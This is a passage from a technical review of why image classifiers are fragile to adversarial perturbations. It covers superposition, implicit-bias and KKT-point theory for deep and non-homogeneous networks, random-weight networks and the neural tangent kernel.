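The overlap predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. The high correlation with two dimensions is partly unavoidable, because a perturbation there has few ways to move an image from one class to another.

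However, reducing the overlap barely made the networks more robust. The network with the widest layer had about a fifth of the overlap of the one with the narrowest, but its robust accuracy was only 2.3 percentage points higher. After the attack, the network with two dimensions still correctly classified about 20% of the images it had classified correctly before, and the network with ten dimensions about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues cite the flat robust accuracy as evidence that the vulnerability is not just a loss of capacity. It also suggests that overlap between classes in the last layer influences attacks on these networks but is not the main reason they succeed. Superposition in earlier layers could still be a cause, since the experiment did not control it.

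Measuring superposition in earlier layers is difficult because nobody has a list of the features they represent. Researchers estimate these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds the layer's activations on each input from only a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet against l2 attacks of different sizes. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder could rebuild its activations with a given number of directions. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but a robust network's activations might be easier to rebuild for other reasons, such as containing less fine detail.

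They also found that PGD images activated more of the autoencoder's features than clean images did, an average of 351 versus 126 in the last group of layers. That would be expected if attacks work by slightly changing many features. But the autoencoder might also need more features to describe any activations unlike those it was trained on.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different result with another measure. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share of the total activation and took the exponential of the entropy of these shares to get an effective number of features. Four equally active features count as four, while one dominant feature and three faint ones count as little more than one. They then divided this effective number by the number of neurons to measure superposition.

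Adversarial training sometimes raised the effective number of features and sometimes lowered it. The number as much as doubled on two-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but fell by up to 60% on ten-class versions. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers but rose up to fourfold in the deep ones, and that rise disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. So a network can apparently become more robust without representing fewer features. This evidence is inconclusive, though, because the measure reflects how evenly the features are used, not how much their directions overlap. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it to compare networks, not as a literal count of features.

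### Which features adversarial training drops

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examined why adversarial training lowers superposition in toy networks. The networks again had 100 features and 20 hidden units. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called the smaller ones non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at each of the four sparsity levels tested, from 0.78 to 0.90. The ordinary network represented all 100 features at the two highest levels.

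On this account, the data determine which features are easy to attack, adversarial training discards those features, and superposition falls because fewer features remain. The fall in superposition therefore needn't be what makes the network robust. At the two highest sparsity levels, the number of features per dimension falls from 5 to 1.5, so the robust network still uses some superposition.

The clean result is largely due to how Elimadi constructed the data. The attacks were one tenth as long as the average input, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a non-robust feature was never larger than 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase such a feature even if it had a dimension to itself. Dropping it also added little to the loss, which depends on squared errors, so a feature 30 times smaller contributes about 900 times less. These features are also non-robust in a looser sense than Ilyas and colleagues',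 since the task has no labels for them to predict.

Elimadi also tested data in which all features were the same size. Adversarial training still made the network drop more features than ordinary training did, even though no feature was inherently easier to attack than another. This fits the idea that overlap itself causes some of the fragility. However, Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels because the difference appeared consistently in that range.

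### Whether fragility requires superposition

The toy experiments are good evidence that superposition can cause fragility, but networks can be fragile without any shortage of dimensions. Richardson and Weiss's network was fragile on noisy copies of two faces, although a single direction is enough to tell the faces apart. Min and Vidal's ReLU network had 2,000 hidden neurons for ten clusters and still averaged them. Stevinson and colleagues also conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider the link established in controlled examples but its importance in deep networks unresolved.

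In the toy networks, superposition also produces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness that depends on width. A narrow network can become more robust by representing fewer features, but its reconstructions get worse. A network with a dimension for every feature does not face this trade-off. The accuracy lost in adversarial training could therefore come from an architecture that is too narrow for the data, even if a wider network could be both accurate and robust.

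Making a network somewhat wider may not reduce superposition. When there are far more features than dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the hidden dimensions doubles the number of features the network represents, so the number per dimension stays the same. Added width reduces superposition only once the network has few features left to add. This could explain why wider convolutional networks stayed fragile in earlier experiments, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because nobody knows how many features photographs contain.

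Training can also reduce the number of dimensions a network uses. Stevinson and colleagues increased the weight decay in a vision transformer whose last layer had 384 dimensions. The number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in its activations fell from 29 to 6. Attacks also followed the overlap between classes more closely, as they had with a narrow layer.

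## How far the two-layer theory reaches deep networks

The fragility proofs for two-layer networks have two steps. The first is that gradient flow approaches a KKT point of the parameter-space margin problem, and the second is that, on certain data, every such point gives a fragile network. Lyu and Li proved the first step for homogeneous networks of any depth. Vardi and colleagues proved the second only for two-layer networks, which were also the only networks they tested. In 2022 they listed deeper ReLU networks as an open question.

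### The weights of a deep network at a KKT point

The first-layer weights of a deep homogeneous network still have a simple form. At a KKT point, the input weights of first-layer neuron j are

wⱼ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ gᵢⱼ xᵢ,

where gᵢⱼ is the rate at which the score on example i changes with the input to neuron j. Each neuron is therefore still a weighted sum of training examples, or of image patches in a convolutional network.

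In a two-layer network, gᵢⱼ is the output weight vⱼ if example i switches neuron j on, and zero otherwise. Its nonzero values have the same sign for every example, so a neuron either always raises the score or always lowers it. The fragility proof uses this to show that subtracting the signed sum of the training examples shifts every neuron's input in the direction that helps the attacker.

This no longer holds with a third layer. Suppose two first-layer neurons have outputs h₁ and h₂, and the layers above compute 3σ(h₁ − h₂) − h₁. If h₁ is clearly larger than h₂, raising h₁ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2. If h₁ is clearly smaller, the same change lowers the score by 0.1. The first neuron's weights can then include positive examples with either sign, so nobody can say in general whether the attack raises or lowers that neuron's input, or how that changes the score. Deep networks may still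 be fragile in this direction, but the two-layer proof does not show it.

The two-layer theorem comes closer to applying to the last two layers. At a KKT point, they satisfy the same kind of conditions as a two-layer network whose training examples are the activations of the layer below. But the theorem requires those activations to be nearly perpendicular, and ReLU activations tend to point in similar directions because they are never negative. If two perpendicular inputs pass through a wide layer of random ReLU neurons, the cosine between their activations is 1/π, or about 0.32. It rises to 0.49 after a second layer and 0.60 after a third. At a cosine of 0.32, the condition in the theorem of Vardi and colleagues allows only one training example.

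Training changes these angles and might separate the activations enough. Even then, the theorem would only provide a small perturbation of the activations, and an attacker would still need to produce that perturbation with a small change to the image. The argument from KKT point to fragility is therefore only an analogy for deep networks.

Depth may also make it harder to predict robustness from KKT points alone. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that in many cases the KKT point that gradient flow approaches is not even a local optimum of the margin problem. The two-layer theorem still holds in these cases because it covers every KKT point. But if a deep network has both robust and non-robust KKT points, its robustness depends on which one training approaches, and that can depend on the starting weights.

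### Biases, residual connections, normalization and attention

The KKT theorem requires a homogeneous network, and most modern networks are not homogeneous. In a small network with the score vσ(wx + b) + a, doubling all four parameters quadruples the first term but only doubles the final bias a. Biases in the first layer preserve homogeneity, but biases in later layers break it. So do residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. In his 2022 survey, Vardi wrote that the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks such as ResNets was not well understood.

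Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, allowed the parameters to grow at different rates. In the small network, doubling v, w and b and quadrupling a does quadruple the whole score. They call networks with this kind of scaling quasi-homogeneous, and the class includes networks with biases, residual connections and normalization layers. They proved that gradient flow again approaches a KKT point, but of a problem that minimises the size of only the fastest-growing parameters. These are just the last layer's biases in an ordinary fully connected network, and the last layer's weights and biases in a ResNet-18 with batch normalization.

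This removes the starting point of the fragility proof. For every parameter outside the minimised group, the KKT conditions set the sum in the formula for wⱼ to zero. The sum no longer equals the neuron's weights, so it doesn't reveal which training examples the neuron contains.

Kunin and colleagues also found that this kind of training can itself destroy robustness. They trained a linear classifier to separate two balls of radius r, centred on opposite sides of the origin at distance 1 from it. With ordinary weights, gradient flow finds the boundary halfway between the balls, at a distance of 1 − r from each. They then wrote the weights on some coordinates as products of several parameters. The classifier can still represent the same boundaries, but gradient flow now minimises only the weights on the other coordinates.

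The table applies their formula to a case in which the part of each centre that lies along the product coordinates has length 0.5.

| Radius of the balls | Distance to the boundary, ordinary weights | Distance to the boundary, some weights as products |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 0.501 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

As the balls shrink, the task gets easier, yet the second classifier becomes less robust. The product coordinates alone can by then almost separate the balls, and using them carries no penalty in the margin problem. The classifier therefore loses most of its weight on the other coordinates, and its boundary ends up almost touching the balls. Numerical training confirmed this loss of robustness. The example supports the training account, because the data and the available classifiers stay the same and only the parameters differ. However,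 it concerns a linear model with an artificial parameterization.

Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, studied networks that are homogeneous except for terms that grow more slowly with the weights. In the small network above, multiplying every parameter by 100 multiplies the first term by 10,000 but the final bias by only 100, so the bias hardly matters once the weights are large. Cai and colleagues proved that gradient flow approaches a KKT point of the margin problem for a simplified network that keeps only the fastest-growing terms, without the later biases and the skip paths of the residual connections.

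| Component | Effect of multiplying all the weights by c | Covered by Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Later biases | They grow more slowly than the rest of the score | Yes |
| Residual connections | The skip path grows more slowly than the path through the block | Yes |
| Linear or ReLU attention | The output grows roughly as a fixed power of c | Yes |
| Softmax attention | The attention weights stay between 0 and 1 | No |
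| Batch normalization | The normalized activations do not change | No |

Attention layers, the central component of transformers, combine information from different parts of the input using attention weights that depend on the input. The theorem excludes standard transformers because they calculate these attention weights with softmax and because they use normalization. The KKT result also requires the network's score to change smoothly with the network's weights, which rules out ReLU but allows smooth alternatives such as GELU. For ReLU networks, Cai and colleagues still prove that the normalized margin grows almost steadily and that the direction of the network's weights converges.

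The two theorems seem to disagree about biases, because one minimises only the final bias and the other leaves it out, but they apply under different conditions. Kunin and colleagues assume that the network cannot separate the training data without its highest-rate parameters, whereas Cai and colleagues' condition implies that the fastest-growing terms alone can separate the data. Cai and colleagues' condition seems more relevant, because a large network can usually fit its training data without a final bias. Kunin and colleagues also conjecture that training discards the highest-rate parameters when the network can separate the data without them, which would reconcile the two results.

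Normalization also affects the averaging argument. Kunin and colleagues show that if a network is flexible enough and normalizes its last hidden layer, the best solution of its margin problem exhibits neural collapse, meaning that all training images of a class have the same activations in that layer and the classes are equally far apart. With two classes, the final classifier then receives only two clusters, but averaging does serious damage only when there are many clusters. If a network gets close to this solution, its fragility has to come from how the earlier layers turn images into activations. Training may instead stop at a worse KKT point where the classes have not collapsed.

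### The other assumptions about data and training

Adding depth does not relax the conditions on the data, which photographs do not meet. Even without noise, ten clusters satisfy the conditions of Frei and colleagues only if the cosine between any two centres is at most about 0.01, which means the centres are within 0.6 degrees of perpendicular. These conditions also guarantee that a flat boundary can separate the classes, although deep networks are most useful when no flat boundary can. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their result holds for many more clusters. Vardi and colleagues have a version of their theorem that covers training sets of any size and requires only the lowest-scoring examples to be nearly perpendicular, but Frei and colleagues note that it is hard to tell in advance when data will meet this requirement.

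The proofs for clusters also assume that every label is correct. Dropping this assumption would probably not make the networks robust, because memorizing wrong labels itself makes networks fragile, as in Nakkiran's black and white images. It would mainly cast doubt on the other conclusion, that the fragile network classifies new examples well. According to Frei and colleagues, as of 2023 all useful guarantees that nonlinear networks classify new examples well after fitting noisy labels required fewer examples than input dimensions.

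The assumption of infinitely small steps is less of a problem. Cai and colleagues extended their results to gradient descent with any fixed step size, provided the network is smooth and the loss first becomes low enough for that step size. Lyu and Li also covered gradient descent and showed that training passes through an approximate KKT point after a finite time.

The optimizer matters more because it changes which margin problem training solves. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) proves that in deep homogeneous networks, each steepest descent method approaches KKT points of its own margin problem. These methods include gradient descent, which favours weights with a small Euclidean length, and sign descent, which favours weights whose largest absolute value is small. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* states the KKT conditions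 for a general measure of weight size. If that measure is the largest absolute weight, the sum in the formula for wⱼ is zero for every smaller weight, so it no longer determines those weights. The fragility proof relies on the Euclidean version, so it does not carry over directly to sign descent, even with two layers.

In *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) proved a similar theorem for mirror flow, which generalizes gradient flow by measuring changes to the weights in a different geometry. They found that one version of mirror flow can take exponentially longer than another to approach the same solution. In their experiments with two-layer and three-layer networks, some versions produced networks that used only a few hidden neurons, while others produced networks that used many. Two training methods that approach the same solution can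 therefore produce different networks in any realistic amount of time.

Training to the limit is the least realistic assumption. Even the two-neuron network converges slowly, at a rate of 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Networks with residual connections take even longer to approach the limit. Cai and colleagues calculate that a ResNet-18 without batch normalization behaves, for large weights, like a homogeneous network whose score grows as the 18th power of the weights. They prove that the length of the weight vector then grows like (ln t)^(1/18). Going from a thousand units of training time to a million doubles ln t but makes the weight vector only about 4% longer. The skip paths lose their influence only as the weights grow, so no real training run would get near the simplified network that the theorem describes.

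When training stops after a finite time, the starting weights can affect which solution it reaches. Vardi's survey describes deep linear networks in which each layer only rescales each input separately. With large starting weights, stopping at a fixed loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰, leads to a solution with a small Euclidean length, while training indefinitely leads to a sparser one. The proof by Li and colleagues applies to finite training time, but only for two-layer networks.

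### Deep networks with random weights

Some theorems prove that deep networks have adversarial examples, but they assume random weights. The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier with the score w · x, where w points in a random direction in n dimensions. A random direction is almost perpendicular to any given image x, so the size of the score is typically about 1/√n of its maximum, ‖w‖‖x‖. The distance from the image to the boundary is the size of the score divided by ‖w‖, or about ‖x‖/√n.

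For CIFAR-10 this is 1.8% of the image's length. An image with every pixel value at one half has a length of about 28, so a perturbation of about 0.5 would change its label. That happens to be the usual l2 limit for CIFAR-10.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved the same for random ReLU networks of any fixed depth. Without biases, such a network's score at x is exactly the dot product of x with the gradient of the score at x. The gradient points in a nearly random direction, so the score is small compared with the gradient, as in the linear case. Moving the input switches some neurons on or off, which changes the gradient, but Bartlett and colleagues showed that this change is small over the distance an attacker needs, so the network is almost linear there.

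Their theorem generalizes results by Daniely and Shacham (2020) for networks whose layers narrow rapidly and by Bubeck and three co-authors (2021) for two-layer networks. Frei and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper by Montanari and Wu on random networks with general activation functions.

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues requires enormous networks. Even with one hidden layer and the proof's unspecified constant set to 1, the input needs about 10⁷⁸⁰ dimensions. The argument fails for very deep networks. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, a random network gives almost the same score to every input of the same length, so small perturbations cannot change its output class. This fits the rising cosines above, which show that each random ReLU layer makes different inputs more alike.

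These results do little to explain why trained networks are fragile. In a random network, the score is small because the gradient is unrelated to the image, and training changes that. For example, if a linear classifier starts with random weights and learns to separate two distant points, its weights turn towards the line between them, and it can become as robust as any classifier for those points. A random network also classifies no better than chance, so its fragility cannot show whether accurate classifiers have to be fragile.

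Frei and colleagues conclude that these theorems cannot explain adversarial examples in trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether a network with random starting weights stays almost linear during training. The clearest link between random and trained networks comes from Melamed and colleagues, who proved that random starting weights remain after training in input directions the data do not use. Their proof covers only two-layer networks.

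### Infinitely wide networks

Theory does cover the training of deep networks in another limit, where the layers are extremely wide and the weights have a suitable scale. Each weight then barely moves during training, and the network behaves like a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the score with respect to the starting weights. The dot product of two images' gradients is called the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how much learning from one image affects the score on the other.

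*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* splits the kernel into its eigenvectors and derives one feature from each. The trained network's score is the sum of these features. *Kernels, Data & Physics* reports that the features fall into robust and non-robust groups for several common architectures and standard image tasks. The useful but non-robust features look like random patterns to people.

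A simple kernel, the dot product of two images, shows how such a feature can be brittle. Its eigenvectors correspond to the directions in which the training images vary, and its eigenvalues measure how much they vary in each direction. Suppose two features contribute equally to fitting the labels, but one has an eigenvalue 100 times smaller. A perturbation one-tenth as long is then enough to change that feature as much as the other. The variances in the two-coordinate example based on Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian model also differ by a factor of 100.

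The architecture determines the kernel's formula, and the training images determine the values it produces. A feature's brittleness therefore depends on both, because another architecture would derive different features from the same images, and an architecture has no such features until it is applied to particular images.

Infinitely wide networks of this kind do not learn new internal features, so the limit leaves out an important part of deep learning. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* therefore also tracks how the kernel of ordinary, finite networks changes during training. Under adversarial training, the kernel settles much earlier than under ordinary training, and the network gives much stronger priority to features with large eigenvalues. If features with small eigenvalues are usually the brittle ones, as in the simple example, this would help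 explain why adversarial training works. Kernel theory thus covers deep networks only without feature learning, and the proofs of Frei and colleagues, which do include feature learning, apply only to two-layer networks.

### The predicted fooling direction

Researchers can look in deep networks for the direction that fools two-layer ones, which is the signed sum of the training examples or cluster centres. Vardi and colleagues point out a similar phenomenon in deep image classifiers, where researchers have found universal perturbations, each of which changes a network's answer on many images.

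This resemblance is only weak evidence for the two-layer mechanism, because other mechanisms would produce it too. A linear classifier, for example, has the same most effective perturbation direction for every input, regardless of how its weights were set. Measuring the angle between a deep network's universal perturbation and the signed sum of its training images would be more informative. Li and colleagues came closest to this test in their CIFAR-10 experiments, but they measured averages of extracted features, not a direction in the space of images.
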